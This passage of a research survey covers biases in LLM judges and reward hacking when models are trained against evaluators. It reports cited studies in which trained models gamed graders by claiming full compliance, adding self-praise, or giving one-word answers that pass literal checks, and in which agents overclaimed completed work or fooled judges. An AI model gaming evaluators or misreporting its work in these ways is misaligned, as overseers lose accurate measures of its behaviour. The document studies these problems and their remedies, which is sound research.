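| IFEval, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 23 of 64 (36%) | 37% | 0.98 |
| IFEval, Gemma 3 27B | 89% | 94 of 99 (95%) | 88% | 1.08 |
| IFEval, Qwen3 235B | 89% | 52 of 65 (80%) | 62% | 1.30 |
| IFEval, GPT-5 | 91% | 7 of 32 (22%) | 15% | 1.47 |
| LiveCodeBench, Llama 4 Maverick | 79% | 1,629 of 2,095 (78%) | 58% | 1.34 |
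| LiveCodeBench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95% | 253 of 853 (30%) | 17% | 1.78 |
| LiveCodeBench, GPT-OSS-120B | 91% | 115 of 578 (20%) | 3.3% | 5.97 |
| LiveCodeBench, GPT-5 | 97% | 128 of 337 (38%) | 1.9% | 20.15 |

Eleven of the twelve ratios on IFEval were above 1, but only those of Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 235B significantly. GPT-5 had the highest ratio, but it violated only 32 instructions. As the evaluator, it wrongly passed 7 of these violations, about two more than expected from its error rate on unrelated models.

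GPT-5's verdicts on LiveCodeBench were 97% accurate, even though it marked as passed 38% of the tests that its own programs had failed. Those failed tests were too rare to affect its overall accuracy much. GPT-5 gave about 70,000 verdicts, and the 128 false passes on its own programs make up less than 0.2% of them. If it had marked all 337 of those failed tests as passed, its accuracy would have fallen by only another 0.3 points.

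The ratio is also high because GPT-5 made so few mistakes on other models' programs. Llama 4 Maverick has a ratio of only 1.34, but it wrongly passed twice as large a share of its own failed tests as GPT-5 did. A developer who chose between the two by ratio alone would choose the worse judge. The ratio also doesn't show how much a benchmark score will change. GPT-5's programs passed 94% of the tests, so its false passes could raise its measured pass rate by at most 2.3 points.

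The published 95% interval for GPT-5's ratio, 16.6 to 24.6, is probably too narrow. It treats every test as independent, but each problem had about 32 tests, and one bug can make a program fail many of them.

Part of the effect may come from how hard the mistakes are to spot, since GPT-5 wrote the best programs and the bugs in a good program tend to be subtle. When Pombal and colleagues grouped the programs by how hard they were for all twelve judges to evaluate, GPT-5's ratio was between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups and zero in the easiest. They also looked at 209 tests that both GPT-5's and Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs had failed. As a judge, GPT-5 passed its own programs 5.5 times as often as Claude's (95% interval 3.1 to 12.8). Difficulty therefore seems unlikely to explain the whole gap, although two programs can fail the same test for different reasons, one much easier to see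 than the other.

A judge could favour its own work because it recognises that work, or because it makes the same error when judging as it did when writing. A model that has learned the wrong date for the eclipse, 12 August, will write that date in the notice and then accept it as a judge. On LiveCodeBench, nine open models had a combined ratio of 1.88 on their own programs that they recognised and 0.72 on those they didn't. This fits the first explanation, but a program that looks familiar to a judge may also contain mistakes the judge would make. GPT-OSS-120B's results fit the second explanation better. Its ratio was 5.97 on its own programs and 8.95 on those of GPT-5, which comes from the same company. If it were simply favouring itself, the ratio should have been higher on its own programs.

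More reasoning did not reduce bias on IFEval. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 used a set reasoning effort instead of the default, its accuracy rose from 84% to 92%, but its ratio also rose, from 0.98 to about 1.6. This can happen when a judge corrects a larger share of its errors on other models' outputs than on its own.

The third benchmark, HealthBench, contains 5,000 medical conversations and 48,562 human-written criteria, many of them subjective. It has no objective labels, so the researchers used the majority verdict of five judges instead. They compared each judge's scores with the panel's and subtracted the judge's average leniency. By this measure, Gemma 3 4B overrated itself by almost 11 points out of 100, and GPT-5 overrated itself by 4.6, which could change the ranking of leading models. The two Llama judges had ratios below 1, so they were stricter with themselves than with others.

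Gemma's 11 points could partly come from random errors, which pull all scores towards the middle and so raise those of weak models. But Gemma 3 4B overrated the two Llama models by only 1.6 and 0.5 points, even though their scores were lower than its own. The panel may also hide some self-preference, since it included a judge from every family. When the researchers left the judge's own family out of the panel, GPT-OSS-120B's ratio on HealthBench rose from 1.00 to 1.26.

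On IFEval, the nine open judges favoured their own outputs much less when they gave a separate verdict on each constraint in a checklist than when they chose between two responses. But they showed about as little self-preference when they gave a single overall score by estimating the share of constraints met. Judging one constraint at a time led to slightly more self-preference than marking the whole checklist at once. The benefit therefore seems to come from not showing the judge its own output beside another model's.

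A reference answer may help more than detailed criteria. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, had versions of GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 grade each other's answers to 24 exam questions and found no preference for answers from the judge's own model family. On twelve of the questions, removing the detailed criteria but keeping the official answers made no measurable difference. Removing the official answers as well lowered the judges' reliability (the share of score variation that reflects the graded answers rather than the judge) from 0.89 to 0.63.

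Lin's result doesn't contradict that of Pombal and colleagues. He compared average scores, and GPT-5's self-preference on LiveCodeBench would add only about two points to its average, a difference that could easily go undetected with only 24 questions.

### The order of responses and criteria

Older judges often preferred a response because of its position in the prompt. Lukassen and colleagues found that swapping the two responses produced excesses of 37 and 21 points for the two judges from 2024, but at most 6 points for the five from 2026. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five judges pairs of identical responses and found almost no preference for either position.

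Other recent tests found much larger order effects. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), GPT-5.2 contradicted itself on 55.6% of the pairs in one set of long outputs. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), eight judges compared responses that contained advertising, and swapping the order led to inconsistent verdicts 31.4% of the time on average and 24.4% of the time for the most consistent judge. These judges gave a separate preference on each of six criteria, so splitting the question into criteria does not remove order effects if the judge still compares two responses.

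*Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) suggests that the results are mixed because inconsistency depends on how close the two responses are in quality. When they are close, a slight preference for one position can decide the verdict. Identical responses are an exception because the judge can easily call a tie. The typed decision models show the same pattern. Across most of the bias tests, irrelevant changes flipped 30% of verdicts with a probability below 0.6 but only 3% of those above 0.9.

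Judges also differ in which position they favor and how strongly. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 gave biased or inconsistent verdicts on 908 pairs of summaries. It chose whichever summary came second in 794 of these pairs and whichever came first in only one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had far fewer such pairs and favored one position only slightly.

Judging one response at a time removes this problem, but the order of the criteria can still affect the scores. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, had six open models score stories and summaries on several criteria in one prompt, then changed the order of the criteria. In 58 of 60 combinations of judge and criterion, the score depended significantly on the criterion's position. The largest difference was 0.80 points on a five-point scale.

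They also reordered the possible scores. A judge given a list of scores and descriptions is effectively answering a multiple-choice question, and some models favour certain positions. Without such a preference, each of five positions would receive 20% of the choices. On the summaries, Gemma 3 27B chose the last position 31% of the time and the first 12%, while GPT-OSS-20B favoured the first. Averaging over ten orders instead of using one fixed order changed the top-ranked response for 15% to 41% of prompts, although some of these responses probably had nearly equal scores.

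Checking one constraint per call eliminates bias from the order of the criteria, but not a preference for one of the possible answers. Five of the six judges had a stronger position preference with two score options than with three. Those options described quality, so the preference may be weaker for a plain "met" or "violated".

### Length and polished style

A longer response can look more thorough even when it adds nothing. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) suggests that small judges in particular judge quality by length and confident wording. To separate length from content, Soumik had a model expand 50 responses to almost three times their length without adding facts. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the longer version minus the share for the shorter one. It was 0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B, 0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for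 Claude Sonnet 4.

The five newer judges that Lukassen and colleagues tested all penalised padding. They still favoured fuller answers: when the shorter version was incomplete, all five preferred the complete one at least 88% of the time. Penalising padding is better than rewarding it, but it can still make a judge reject the better of two responses. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found almost no length effect in 21 judges on MT-Bench, though it used only one prompt and one way of measuring length. A developer can't assume that a judge will favour longer outputs, or that it will ignore length.

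Formatting had a larger effect in Soumik's tests. The judges compared plain prose with the same content in Markdown formatting, such as headings and bullets. The bias towards formatting was between 0.40 and 0.76 for four judges and 0.10 for GPT-4o. Two people who compared 30 of the pairs chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while the four judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The human sample is small, but it suggests that readability doesn't fully explain the judges' preference. Having the judge reason step by step reduced the bias from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4.

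Presentation still affects newer judges. Padding or an emotional tone lowered the five 2026 judges' average accuracy on questions with definite answers from 94–98% to 77–84%. A test's design can hide such effects. The typical typed decision model penalized responses with invented citations, so its accuracy rose from 66% to 81% when the worse response contained one and fell to 41% when the better response did. A benchmark that put invented citations only in worse responses would record this bias as higher accuracy.

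*Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLMBar, an early test of whether judges are misled by outputs that look good. In each pair, one output follows the instruction and the other does not, though it may look better. Even the best judges of the time had substantial room for improvement. On 200 of these pairs, Soumik's five judges were correct 66.5% to 83.5% of the time with a simple prompt. Step-by-step reasoning raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 74% to 87%.

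Scoring responses one at a time instead of in pairs reduces the influence of style, at least for overall scores. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* found that assertive, long-winded or flattering wording changed pairwise preferences more often than separate scores, even though the prompt told the judges to assess only instruction following. Lin found that longer answers had no advantage when scored with a rubric. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) reports that a model's scores for student essays depended on length less than human scores did when each essay got one overall mark, but slightly more when each trait got its own.

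### Claims that the output complies

A notice might end with the sentence "This notice contains exactly 150 words." An evaluator should check this claim, but evaluators sometimes accept it as evidence. This matters especially for AI agents, which may report work they haven't done, as *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) found.

*RAILS* (2026) tested nine judges on 30 pairs of reports about completed work. The reports in each pair were worded identically, but the work behind one of them was defective. No judge could have known which, so the safe response was to approve neither. Gemini 2.5 Pro approved 43% of the defective work, Mistral Large approved 87%, and the most permissive judge approved 97%. RAILS makes the judge state what kind of evidence it used, and a program then blocks any approval that rests only on the agent's own report. With that rule, none of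 the nine judges approved defective work.

In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), a checklist did not enable judges to reliably distinguish successful agent runs from runs that only appeared successful. On tasks in the AppWorld benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 0.37 probability of ranking a pair of runs correctly without the task description, 0.29 with it and 0.27 with a checklist, all worse than guessing. The judges took long and complex sequences of actions as a sign of completion, even when the agent had never made the required change.

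A judge may defer to a claimed expert verdict even after checking the evidence itself. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) gave four tool-using judges a false note that an expert had already reviewed the run and reached the opposite verdict. The note reversed up to 40% of their correct verdicts. In one case, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved correctly, then failed the run because of the note. In 67% to 75% of their harmful reversals, the two Claude judges had reached the right conclusion before overriding it.

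The note had about half as much effect when it appeared in the agent's work instead of in the instructions. False notes of failure changed more verdicts than false notes of success on four of the five datasets. A statement of compliance inside an output may therefore have less influence than the headline figure suggests. Simple countermeasures reduced the harmful reversals but also made judges ignore notes that would have corrected a mistake. Deliberate manipulation is also a risk. In *Gaming the Judge* (2026), two judges overestimated a misleading agent's success rate by about 20 percentage points.

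### How well the remedies work

The usual remedy for order effects is to run each comparison twice, with the responses swapped, and record a tie if the verdicts disagree. On MT-Bench, Soumik found that this raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with people from 63.5% to 68.2%, with smaller gains for the other four judges. On LLMBar, it made all five judges less accurate, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 73.4% to 62.3%. Every LLMBar comparison has a correct answer, so a tie counts as an error even if one of the two verdicts was right. If the council must choose between two notices, a tie is more useful than a hidden guess because the official then knows to read both.

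A judge that returns probabilities doesn't need this rule, because averaging its probabilities over both orders cancels the position bias. Lukassen and colleagues found that this changed the accuracy of the typed decision models by between −0.2 and +3.8 points, but it requires running the judge twice. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues found that averaging scores over three different orders of the score options gave 70% of the improvement in agreement with people that ten orders gave. Ten runs with the same order gave only 8%. Telling the judge to ignore the order had almost no effect.

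*Beyond the Surface* (2025) found that rewriting all responses in a common style reduced self-preference. This may suit a comparison of factual answers, but it would make a check of the eclipse notice unreliable, because the rewrite could change the word count, turn three bullets into four or make a rude sentence polite.

Pombal and colleagues tested a majority vote of five judges from different model families, a method that does not change the evaluated text. On LiveCodeBench, the vote reduced the ratio for GPT-5's outputs from 20.15 to 4.18 and significantly reduced self-preference for three other panel members. On IFEval, none of the reductions was significant. GPT-5 had only one of the five votes, so much of the remaining 4.18 probably comes from mistakes that the other judges also found hard to notice. On constraints that all twelve models had violated, the panel members' false passes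 coincided more often than expected by chance.

It is less clear how to choose the members. Pombal and colleagues conclude from 2,497 possible panels that the judges' accuracy matters most and the variety of model families matters less. But their analysis predicts the average of the members' individual ratios, which rises with accuracy, so it doesn't show which panel would be least biased. A panel also can't cancel a bias that all its members share. Lukassen and colleagues found that the prompts on which LLM judges changed their verdicts were largely those that affected the typed decision models (correlation 0.95).

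Dropping the constraints that judges disagreed about also reduced self-preference on IFEval. This can make a comparison of models fairer, but the score then covers fewer requirements and probably excludes many of the hard ones. The council can't drop the "polite tone" requirement just because two judges disagree about it, but it can have a person check the notice when they do.

Training a judge for the task does not guarantee less bias. All eight typed decision models were sensitive to order and tone. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone lowered the typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. Two of the eight, Perplexity Decider and Clef, are further-trained versions of Qwen3.8-27B, one of the LLM judges. When the prompt said that most people preferred the worse response, the excess was 6 points for Qwen3.8-27B and 26 and 27 points for the two further-trained versions. The difference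 may be due to the training, the different form of the request or the lack of a written explanation. Typed decision models cost about a thirty-seventh as much as the newer LLM judges, so a developer can afford to repeat the bias tests on examples from the intended task before using one.

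## Experiments that train models against an evaluator

Developers also use an evaluator's scores as the reward in reinforcement learning, the method used to train TIR-Judge. If the evaluator scores one kind of output too highly, training makes that kind more common. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when the score keeps rising while the outputs stop improving or get worse.

Reward hacking can have three causes, and each needs a different remedy. The evaluator can make a mistake, such as accepting the wrong date in the eclipse notice. A check can be too literal, as when a program passes the notice for having exactly three bullet points even though all three are blank. Or the specification can leave something out. If the council's rubric rewards every useful fact but doesn't limit length, a model will learn to write notices that are too long for people to finish reading.

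### From verdicts to a reward

Most of the experiments below use Group Relative Policy Optimization. For each request, the model writes a group of outputs, usually 8 or 16. Training raises the probability of outputs that score above the group's average and lowers the probability of the others. A penalty usually keeps the model from drifting too far from its original behaviour.

This requires a single number for each output. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* gives a general formula for calculating it from a weighted rubric:

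$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the judge finds that the criterion holds and 0 otherwise. Negative weights mark things the output should avoid. Suppose the council gives a weight of 5 to the correct date, 2 to the length, 2 to the polite tone and −1 to any promise of free glasses. A curt notice with the right date, the right length and no such promise scores (5 + 2 + 1)/10 = 0.8. With the wrong date it scores 0.3. If the judge misses the error, the notice still gets 0.8, and training reinforces it as strongly as the same notice with the right date.

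The alternative is to give a reward of 1 only when an output meets every criterion. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdvancedIF*, compared this with rewarding the share of criteria met, using Meta's model Llama 4 Maverick. On their benchmark, the untrained model met all the criteria in 51.4% of requests. Training with the all-or-nothing reward raised this to 58.1%, and training with the share of criteria met raised it to 53.6%. The benchmark counts only full compliance, which favours the stricter reward. The results are also too mixed to support a general rule. On long conversations, the share of criteria worked better (64.4% against 56.4%), but on single requests with many instructions it left the model worse than before training (49.8%, down from 60.7%). A half-and-half mixture of the two rewards has a published average of 55.7%, although its three category scores average only 52.8%.

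Training exposes errors that a fixed test set misses, because the outputs change in response to the evaluator. Suppose an untrained model ends one notice in 1,000 with "This notice meets every requirement", and the evaluator tends to accept that claim as true. A test set of 500 notices has a 61% chance of not containing the sentence, so the evaluator may look reliable. A training run with 22,000 requests and 16 outputs for each will produce about 350 notices that contain it. Each one that receives undeserved credit makes the sentence more likely in later outputs. Picking the highest-scoring of many outputs also concentrates errors, but it leaves the model unchanged.

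### Code for some constraints and a judge for the rest

Researchers who train models to follow instructions often call a constraint *hard* if a program can check it and *soft* if checking it needs human judgment, as in *IFDECORATOR* (2025).

*VERIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) uses code to check the hard constraints (length, format and keywords) and the reasoning model QwQ-32B to judge the soft ones (everything else). Each evaluator returns 1 if the output meets all of its constraints and 0 otherwise. The reward is the average of the two scores, so it can only be 0, 0.5 or 1.

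To build the training set, the researchers took existing requests with good responses, had a model list constraints that each response already met, and added those constraints to the request. This makes contradictory requirements unlikely, because at least one response should meet them all. The set has about 22,000 requests with an average of 6.2 constraints each, and about 78% of the constraints are soft. A model wrote the checking programs, and the researchers found almost no errors when they inspected them.

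They trained the open model Tülu 3 SFT with this evaluator and with several reduced versions of it. The table shows the share of IFEval prompts where the model followed every instruction, its score on the third turn of Multi-IF conversations, and the share of requests it fully met in CFBench, which covers a wide range of constraints.

| Evaluator used in training | IFEval | Multi-IF | CFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
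| No training | 68.4% | 40.3% | 32.0% |
| Code for hard constraints, QwQ-32B for soft | 84.5% | 54.0% | 42.0% |
| QwQ-32B for all constraints | 81.7% | 51.2% | 41.0% |
| QwQ-32B for soft constraints, hard ones unchecked | 76.2% | 52.0% | 39.0% |
| Code for hard constraints, soft ones unchecked | 74.7% | 46.0% | 32.0% |
| Code for hard constraints, Qwen2.5-72B for soft | 76.9% | 48.5% | 38.0% |

The judge contributed more than the code. Without the judge, the model did not improve on CFBench and gained much less on IFEval, even though code can check every constraint in IFEval. The training data had few hard constraints, so the code had little to reward. Replacing QwQ-32B as the judge with Qwen2.5-72B, a larger model that does not reason at length, lowered the IFEval score by 7.6 points. The judge has to check all the soft constraints in one call, which probably makes reasoning more valuable.

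When QwQ-32B judged the hard constraints as well, the trained model scored only 2.8 points lower on IFEval. This was a much smaller loss than expected from the results of a fixed test, in which Peng and colleagues had evaluators choose the better of two responses. QwQ-32B alone was right in 37.4% of pairs, compared with 58.1% for QwQ-32B with code. (Ties presumably counted as errors, since guessing would score 50%.) An evaluator's accuracy on a fixed test can therefore be a poor guide to how well a model trained against it will perform.

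The reward during training can also be misleading. It rose more with the judge alone than with code alone, and Peng and colleagues suggest that the judge may be easier to hack. Training with both the judge and code did no visible harm to the model's other abilities. Its MT-Bench score for general conversation rose from 6.3 to 7.0 out of 10, and its accuracy on school mathematics from 78.8% to 83.4%.

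QwQ-32B took about three minutes on eight processors to score each batch of 512 outputs, roughly 80% of the time per training step. Peng and colleagues therefore trained a judge with 7 billion parameters on 130,000 of QwQ-32B's assessments. The smaller judge scored a batch in two minutes on one processor. The model trained with it reached 80.0% on IFEval, 4.5 points lower than the model trained with QwQ-32B.

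Much smaller judges may be enough if they specialise. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TinyJudge*, found that training with a general LLM judge led to severe reward hacking on soft constraints. They replaced it with a group of specialist judges with as few as 0.6 billion parameters, which had learned from leading models. Across five benchmarks, average performance was about 10% better than the baselines and reward precision was 12% better. Total training was three times as fast. Precision matters because a model learns to exploit undeserved rewards. But a small judge may have weaknesses that only appear after longer training.

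### Judges that make mistakes

He and colleagues trained their judge before using it, on responses in which human annotators had marked each criterion as met or violated and explained why. Training Llama 4 Maverick to imitate about 5,000 of the annotated examples raised its F1 against human verdicts from 0.515 to 0.656. Reinforcement learning on about 14,000 more, with a reward for the share of verdicts that matched the annotators', then raised F1 to 0.728, about the same as o3-mini's 0.723.

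Some early training runs went wrong because the model learned to write "all instructions are followed", or that its response was perfect and met all the requirements, and the judge gave it credit for these claims. One prompt was for an invitation to a child's dragon-themed birthday party with only five exclamation marks. With the original Maverick as judge, the trained model wrote the invitation, counted its exclamation marks, then added one "final" version after another until the text broke off.

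He and colleagues added two criteria to every rubric. The first is that the response has no odd additions, such as long self-evaluations, and the second is that it is complete, with no cut-off last sentence. Under the all-or-nothing reward, a response that fails either one earns nothing. Asked for number jokes for a kindergarten class, a model trained without these criteria followed most jokes with a note on the requirements they met, then repeated the whole set. A model trained with them wrote only the five jokes.

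He and colleagues say the criteria solved the problem, but they support this with examples and don't report how often hacking occurred before and after. A clean response can still break the rules. With the trained judge, the model wrote a tidy dragon invitation that contained ten exclamation marks, twice the limit, an error that a line of code would have caught.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* measures how much of a model's apparent progress in training comes from grading errors by the judge model. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions, using either GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge or GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 scored the same responses against the same rubrics but had no influence on training.

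Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the judge now marked as met but had marked as unmet at the previous check. The *exploitation rate* is the weighted share of these new credits that all three panel members reject:

$$E = \frac{\sum_k w_k N_k J_k}{\sum_k w_k N_k}$$

$N_k$ is 1 if the judge newly credits criterion $k$, and $J_k$ is 1 if the whole panel rejects it. If the judge newly credits 100 criteria of equal weight and the whole panel rejects 39 of them, the rate is 39%.

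| Field and training judge | Judge's agreement with the panel before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science, GPT-4o-mini | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine, GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Science, GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, about two thirds of the criteria the judge newly credited were ones the panel thought the model had not met. The rise in this share during training is better evidence of hacking than the share itself, because the model writes a new response at each check, and an unreliable judge will newly credit some criteria by chance even if the model has learned nothing.

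The two judges had scored much closer together in an ordinary test. On about 3,200 human verdicts in each field, GPT-OSS-120B had a macro-F1 of 80%, about the same as the panel members, while GPT-4o-mini scored 76% in medicine and 75% in science. In training, GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many wrong credits as GPT-OSS-120B. The gap may have been smaller in the test partly because older GPT-4 models had written the responses.

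Training with the weak judge improved the responses at first, then made them worse. In medicine, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then slipped to 0.36, while the training judge's score peaked near the end of the run. On HealthBench, which the researchers graded with GPT-4.1, the model's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then lost about a fifth of that gain by step 450. With the strong judge, it reached 0.319 and stayed close to that level. Larger models, with 14 or 32 billion parameters, had the same problem with the weak judge. Their exploitation rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

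The researchers had GPT-5.4 describe the reason for each of the wrong credits, then grouped the descriptions into three types. The examples here apply them to the eclipse notice:

- **Partial compliance (36.0%).** The criterion has several parts and the judge accepts some of them. The rubric asks for the opening times of both viewing sites, and the notice gives one.
- **Implied content (34.6%).** The judge credits something that the text never states. The rubric asks for a warning about eye damage, and the notice says only that glasses will be available.
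- **Imprecise matching (29.4%).** The judge accepts something related or on the same topic. The rubric asks for the date of the eclipse, and the notice says "this summer".

These shares hardly changed during training and were almost the same for both judges. The most common single mistake, at 32.9% of the total, was checking only one requirement in a criterion that combined two. Splitting such criteria would probably prevent some of these errors, although the researchers did not test this.

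A panel of three leading models is expensive to run at every check. The researchers therefore also tested a warning sign that needs no judge. They had the model write responses with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how probable the model found those responses with and without the rubric:

$$\Delta = \text{average of } \left(\ell_{\text{without rubric}} - \ell_{\text{with rubric}}\right)$$

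Each $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token. $\Delta$ is normally negative and approaches zero as the model learns to write, without seeing the rubric, the kind of response it would write if it could see it. Within each run, the correlation between $\Delta$ and the panel's score was 0.91 to 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. A developer could stop training when $\Delta$ stops rising. The researchers ran each setup only once, so it is unclear how much these results vary between runs.

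### Biases planted on purpose

A real judge has many biases at once, so it is hard to tell which one a model has exploited. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a test environment, CHERRL, in which they know the bias because they put it there. One judge scores each output against the rubric. A second judge looks only for a chosen feature, and the reward is

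$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{rubric}} + \alpha\, b$$

where $b$ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not. In the main experiments, $\alpha$ is 0.5. If the biased reward rises while the rubric score stalls or falls, the model is hacking the planted bias.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on VerIF's training set for instruction following and on HealthBench for medicine. They planted one preference at a time, for certain words, a certain format, blessing phrases or self-praise. Hacking appeared in six of the eight combinations of preference and dataset. The exceptions were blessing phrases in instruction following and the special format in medicine, which the model may have produced too rarely to learn that they earned a bonus.

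For the other six, the researchers estimated when hacking began by finding the first step at which the gap between the two scores was large and the feature was common among high-scoring outputs. They also calculated an odds ratio from the first 60 steps. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in successful outputs than in unsuccessful outputs.

| Training task | Planted preference | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking began |
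|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instruction following | Certain format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instruction following | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Medicine | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 |
| Medicine | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Medicine | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |

On both tasks, hacking began later when the feature was less common in successful outputs. Wang and colleagues suggest that a feature that often accompanies good work spreads along with it, so the model finds the bonus sooner. Six runs are too few to establish this, but the order stayed the same when the researchers changed the size of the bonus in some runs. Self-praise began last on both tasks, so a developer who tests a judge in a trial run of 200 steps could miss the behaviour that He and colleagues encountered.

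The hacking seems to have spread faster when the model could produce the feature easily. When Wang and colleagues asked for each feature directly, Qwen3-4B produced the words, blessings and self-praise at least 95% of the time but the format only 66% of the time. The format also spread much more slowly after hacking began.

Of the planted biases, a bonus for self-praise did the most damage. On IFBench, a set of instructions that programs can check, Qwen3-4B scored 31.7% before training, 33.3% after training without a planted bias, and 23.7% after training with the self-praise bonus. On HealthBench, the corresponding scores were 42.8, 47.4 and 36.1. The bonus of 0.5 is probably larger than most natural biases, so real judges may cause slower and milder reward hacking.

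Because the researchers know roughly when hacking began, they can also test ways to detect it. They built an agent that reads only the training logs, compares early outputs with late ones and searches for the step where a suspicious pattern starts. Its estimates for the six runs were off by an average of 20 steps. Two simpler monitors, which followed a fixed procedure at each step, missed the hacking in three runs.

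### Checks that are too literal

A model can pass a check without doing the task, even when the checker is a word-counting program that flattery can't influence. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) show this in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* with IFBench, which adds a constraint such as "include exactly five numbers" to an ordinary request. Given one request without the constraint, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote a full explanation, which three judges rated 9.33 out of 10. With the constraint added, its whole response was "No. 0 1 2 3 4,". The judges rated this 2.00, but the program passed it because it contains five numbers.

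The program was right about the numbers, but nothing checked whether the response gave the explanation that the request also asked for. Among leading models, those with higher IFBench scores tended to have lower response quality. Yoon and colleagues compared three OLMo 3 models before and after a final stage of reinforcement learning that included instructions checked by code. After that stage, all three models met more constraints but gave worse answers.

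That training also included other tasks, so the researchers ran a more direct experiment with five setups of small open models. They used about 95,000 requests with one to five constraints each, and the reward was the share of constraints that passed the programs' checks. On average, the share of IFBench requests for which the models met every constraint rose from 27.0% to 44.9%, while GPT-5.6 Sol's rating of response quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10.

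For example, one user asked what a piece of code does, with no word repeated more than five times, and the trained model answered only "config". Another asked for definitions of four musical forms in a list with "!?!?" in place of bullet points. The trained model listed the four names with the marker but left out the definitions. A very short answer can safely avoid repeating a word, and answers shortened most on the word-level constraints, which the original models had struggled with most. Quality fell by 2.05 points on requests where the model had failed the program's check before training and passed it afterwards. It also fell by 1.26 points where the model had passed both times, so training worsened answers that had needed no correction.

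The correction that Yoon and colleagues propose, CALIF, uses the original model to test whether a response still looks like an answer to the request. It works as follows:

1. Before training, the original model answers each request twice, once with the constraints and once without them.
2. The same model calculates how probable each answer is given the request alone, as an average log-probability per token. These two values, $\ell_0$ for the constrained answer and $\ell_1$ for the unconstrained one, are the lower and upper limits.
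3. During training, the original model calculates the same value, $\ell$, for each new response.
4. The reward depends on where $\ell$ falls. If $v$ is the share of constraints that the programs pass,

$$R = \begin{cases} v & \text{if } \ell < \ell_0 \\ v + 0.1 & \text{if } \ell_0 \le \ell \le \ell_1 \text{ and } v > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A bare "config" is an improbable reply to a request for an explanation, so it should fall below the lower limit and earn no bonus. The upper limit guards against repetition, which a model can use to make its text more probable because each repeat is easy to predict. The table shows the results for Qwen3-1.7B with and without each limit.

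| Reward | Requests with all constraints met | Response quality (1 to 10) | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 22.2% | 3.98 | 485 |
| Programs only | 41.4% | 2.16 | 152 |
| CALIF | 28.8% | 4.01 | 550 |
| CALIF without the lower limit | 43.0% | 2.16 | 106 |
| CALIF without the upper limit | 30.7% | 3.51 | 780 |
| Programs plus a bonus that grows with probability | 36.8% | 1.91 | 1,677 |

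Across all five setups, CALIF raised the share of requests with all constraints met to 34.6% and kept quality at 4.59. This gain in the share was less than half the gain from using the programs alone, but some of the programs' extra gain came from answers like "config". On three other benchmarks, whose rubrics also cover the content of the answer, models trained with CALIF beat the original models in 40 of 45 comparisons, while models trained with the programs alone did so in 14.

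Simpler remedies were less effective or required more resources. A stronger penalty for drifting from the original model restored Qwen3-1.7B's quality to 3.98, but compliance rose by less than one point. A judge can also assess the answer during training, and *IFDECORATOR* includes a related check of the user's intent. When Yoon and colleagues gave the bonus for a good rating from the larger model Qwen3-30B-A3B, quality was slightly higher than with CALIF, but compliance was two to three points lower. Using a judge also requires a second model in memory and brings back the risk that the trained model learns to fool the judge.

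CALIF assumes that the original model already answers the request well, and it can't supply information that model lacks. If the model gives 12 August as the date of the eclipse, a notice with that date will look like a natural answer even if the date is wrong.

VerIF also uses programs, yet its general scores did not fall, probably because of its judge. Most of VerIF's constraints concern content or style, so a one-word answer would usually lose half the reward.

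### Specifications that leave something out

A strong judge that applies every criterion correctly can still reward a worse response. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* compares the original Qwen2.5-7B with a version trained against the strong judge on medical questions. The three panel models chose between the two models' responses twice, once with the rubric and once without it. They chose the trained model's response on 85.8% of requests with the rubric, but the original model's response on 78.4% without it. The same panel judged the same responses both times, so the reversal can't be due to a weak judge.

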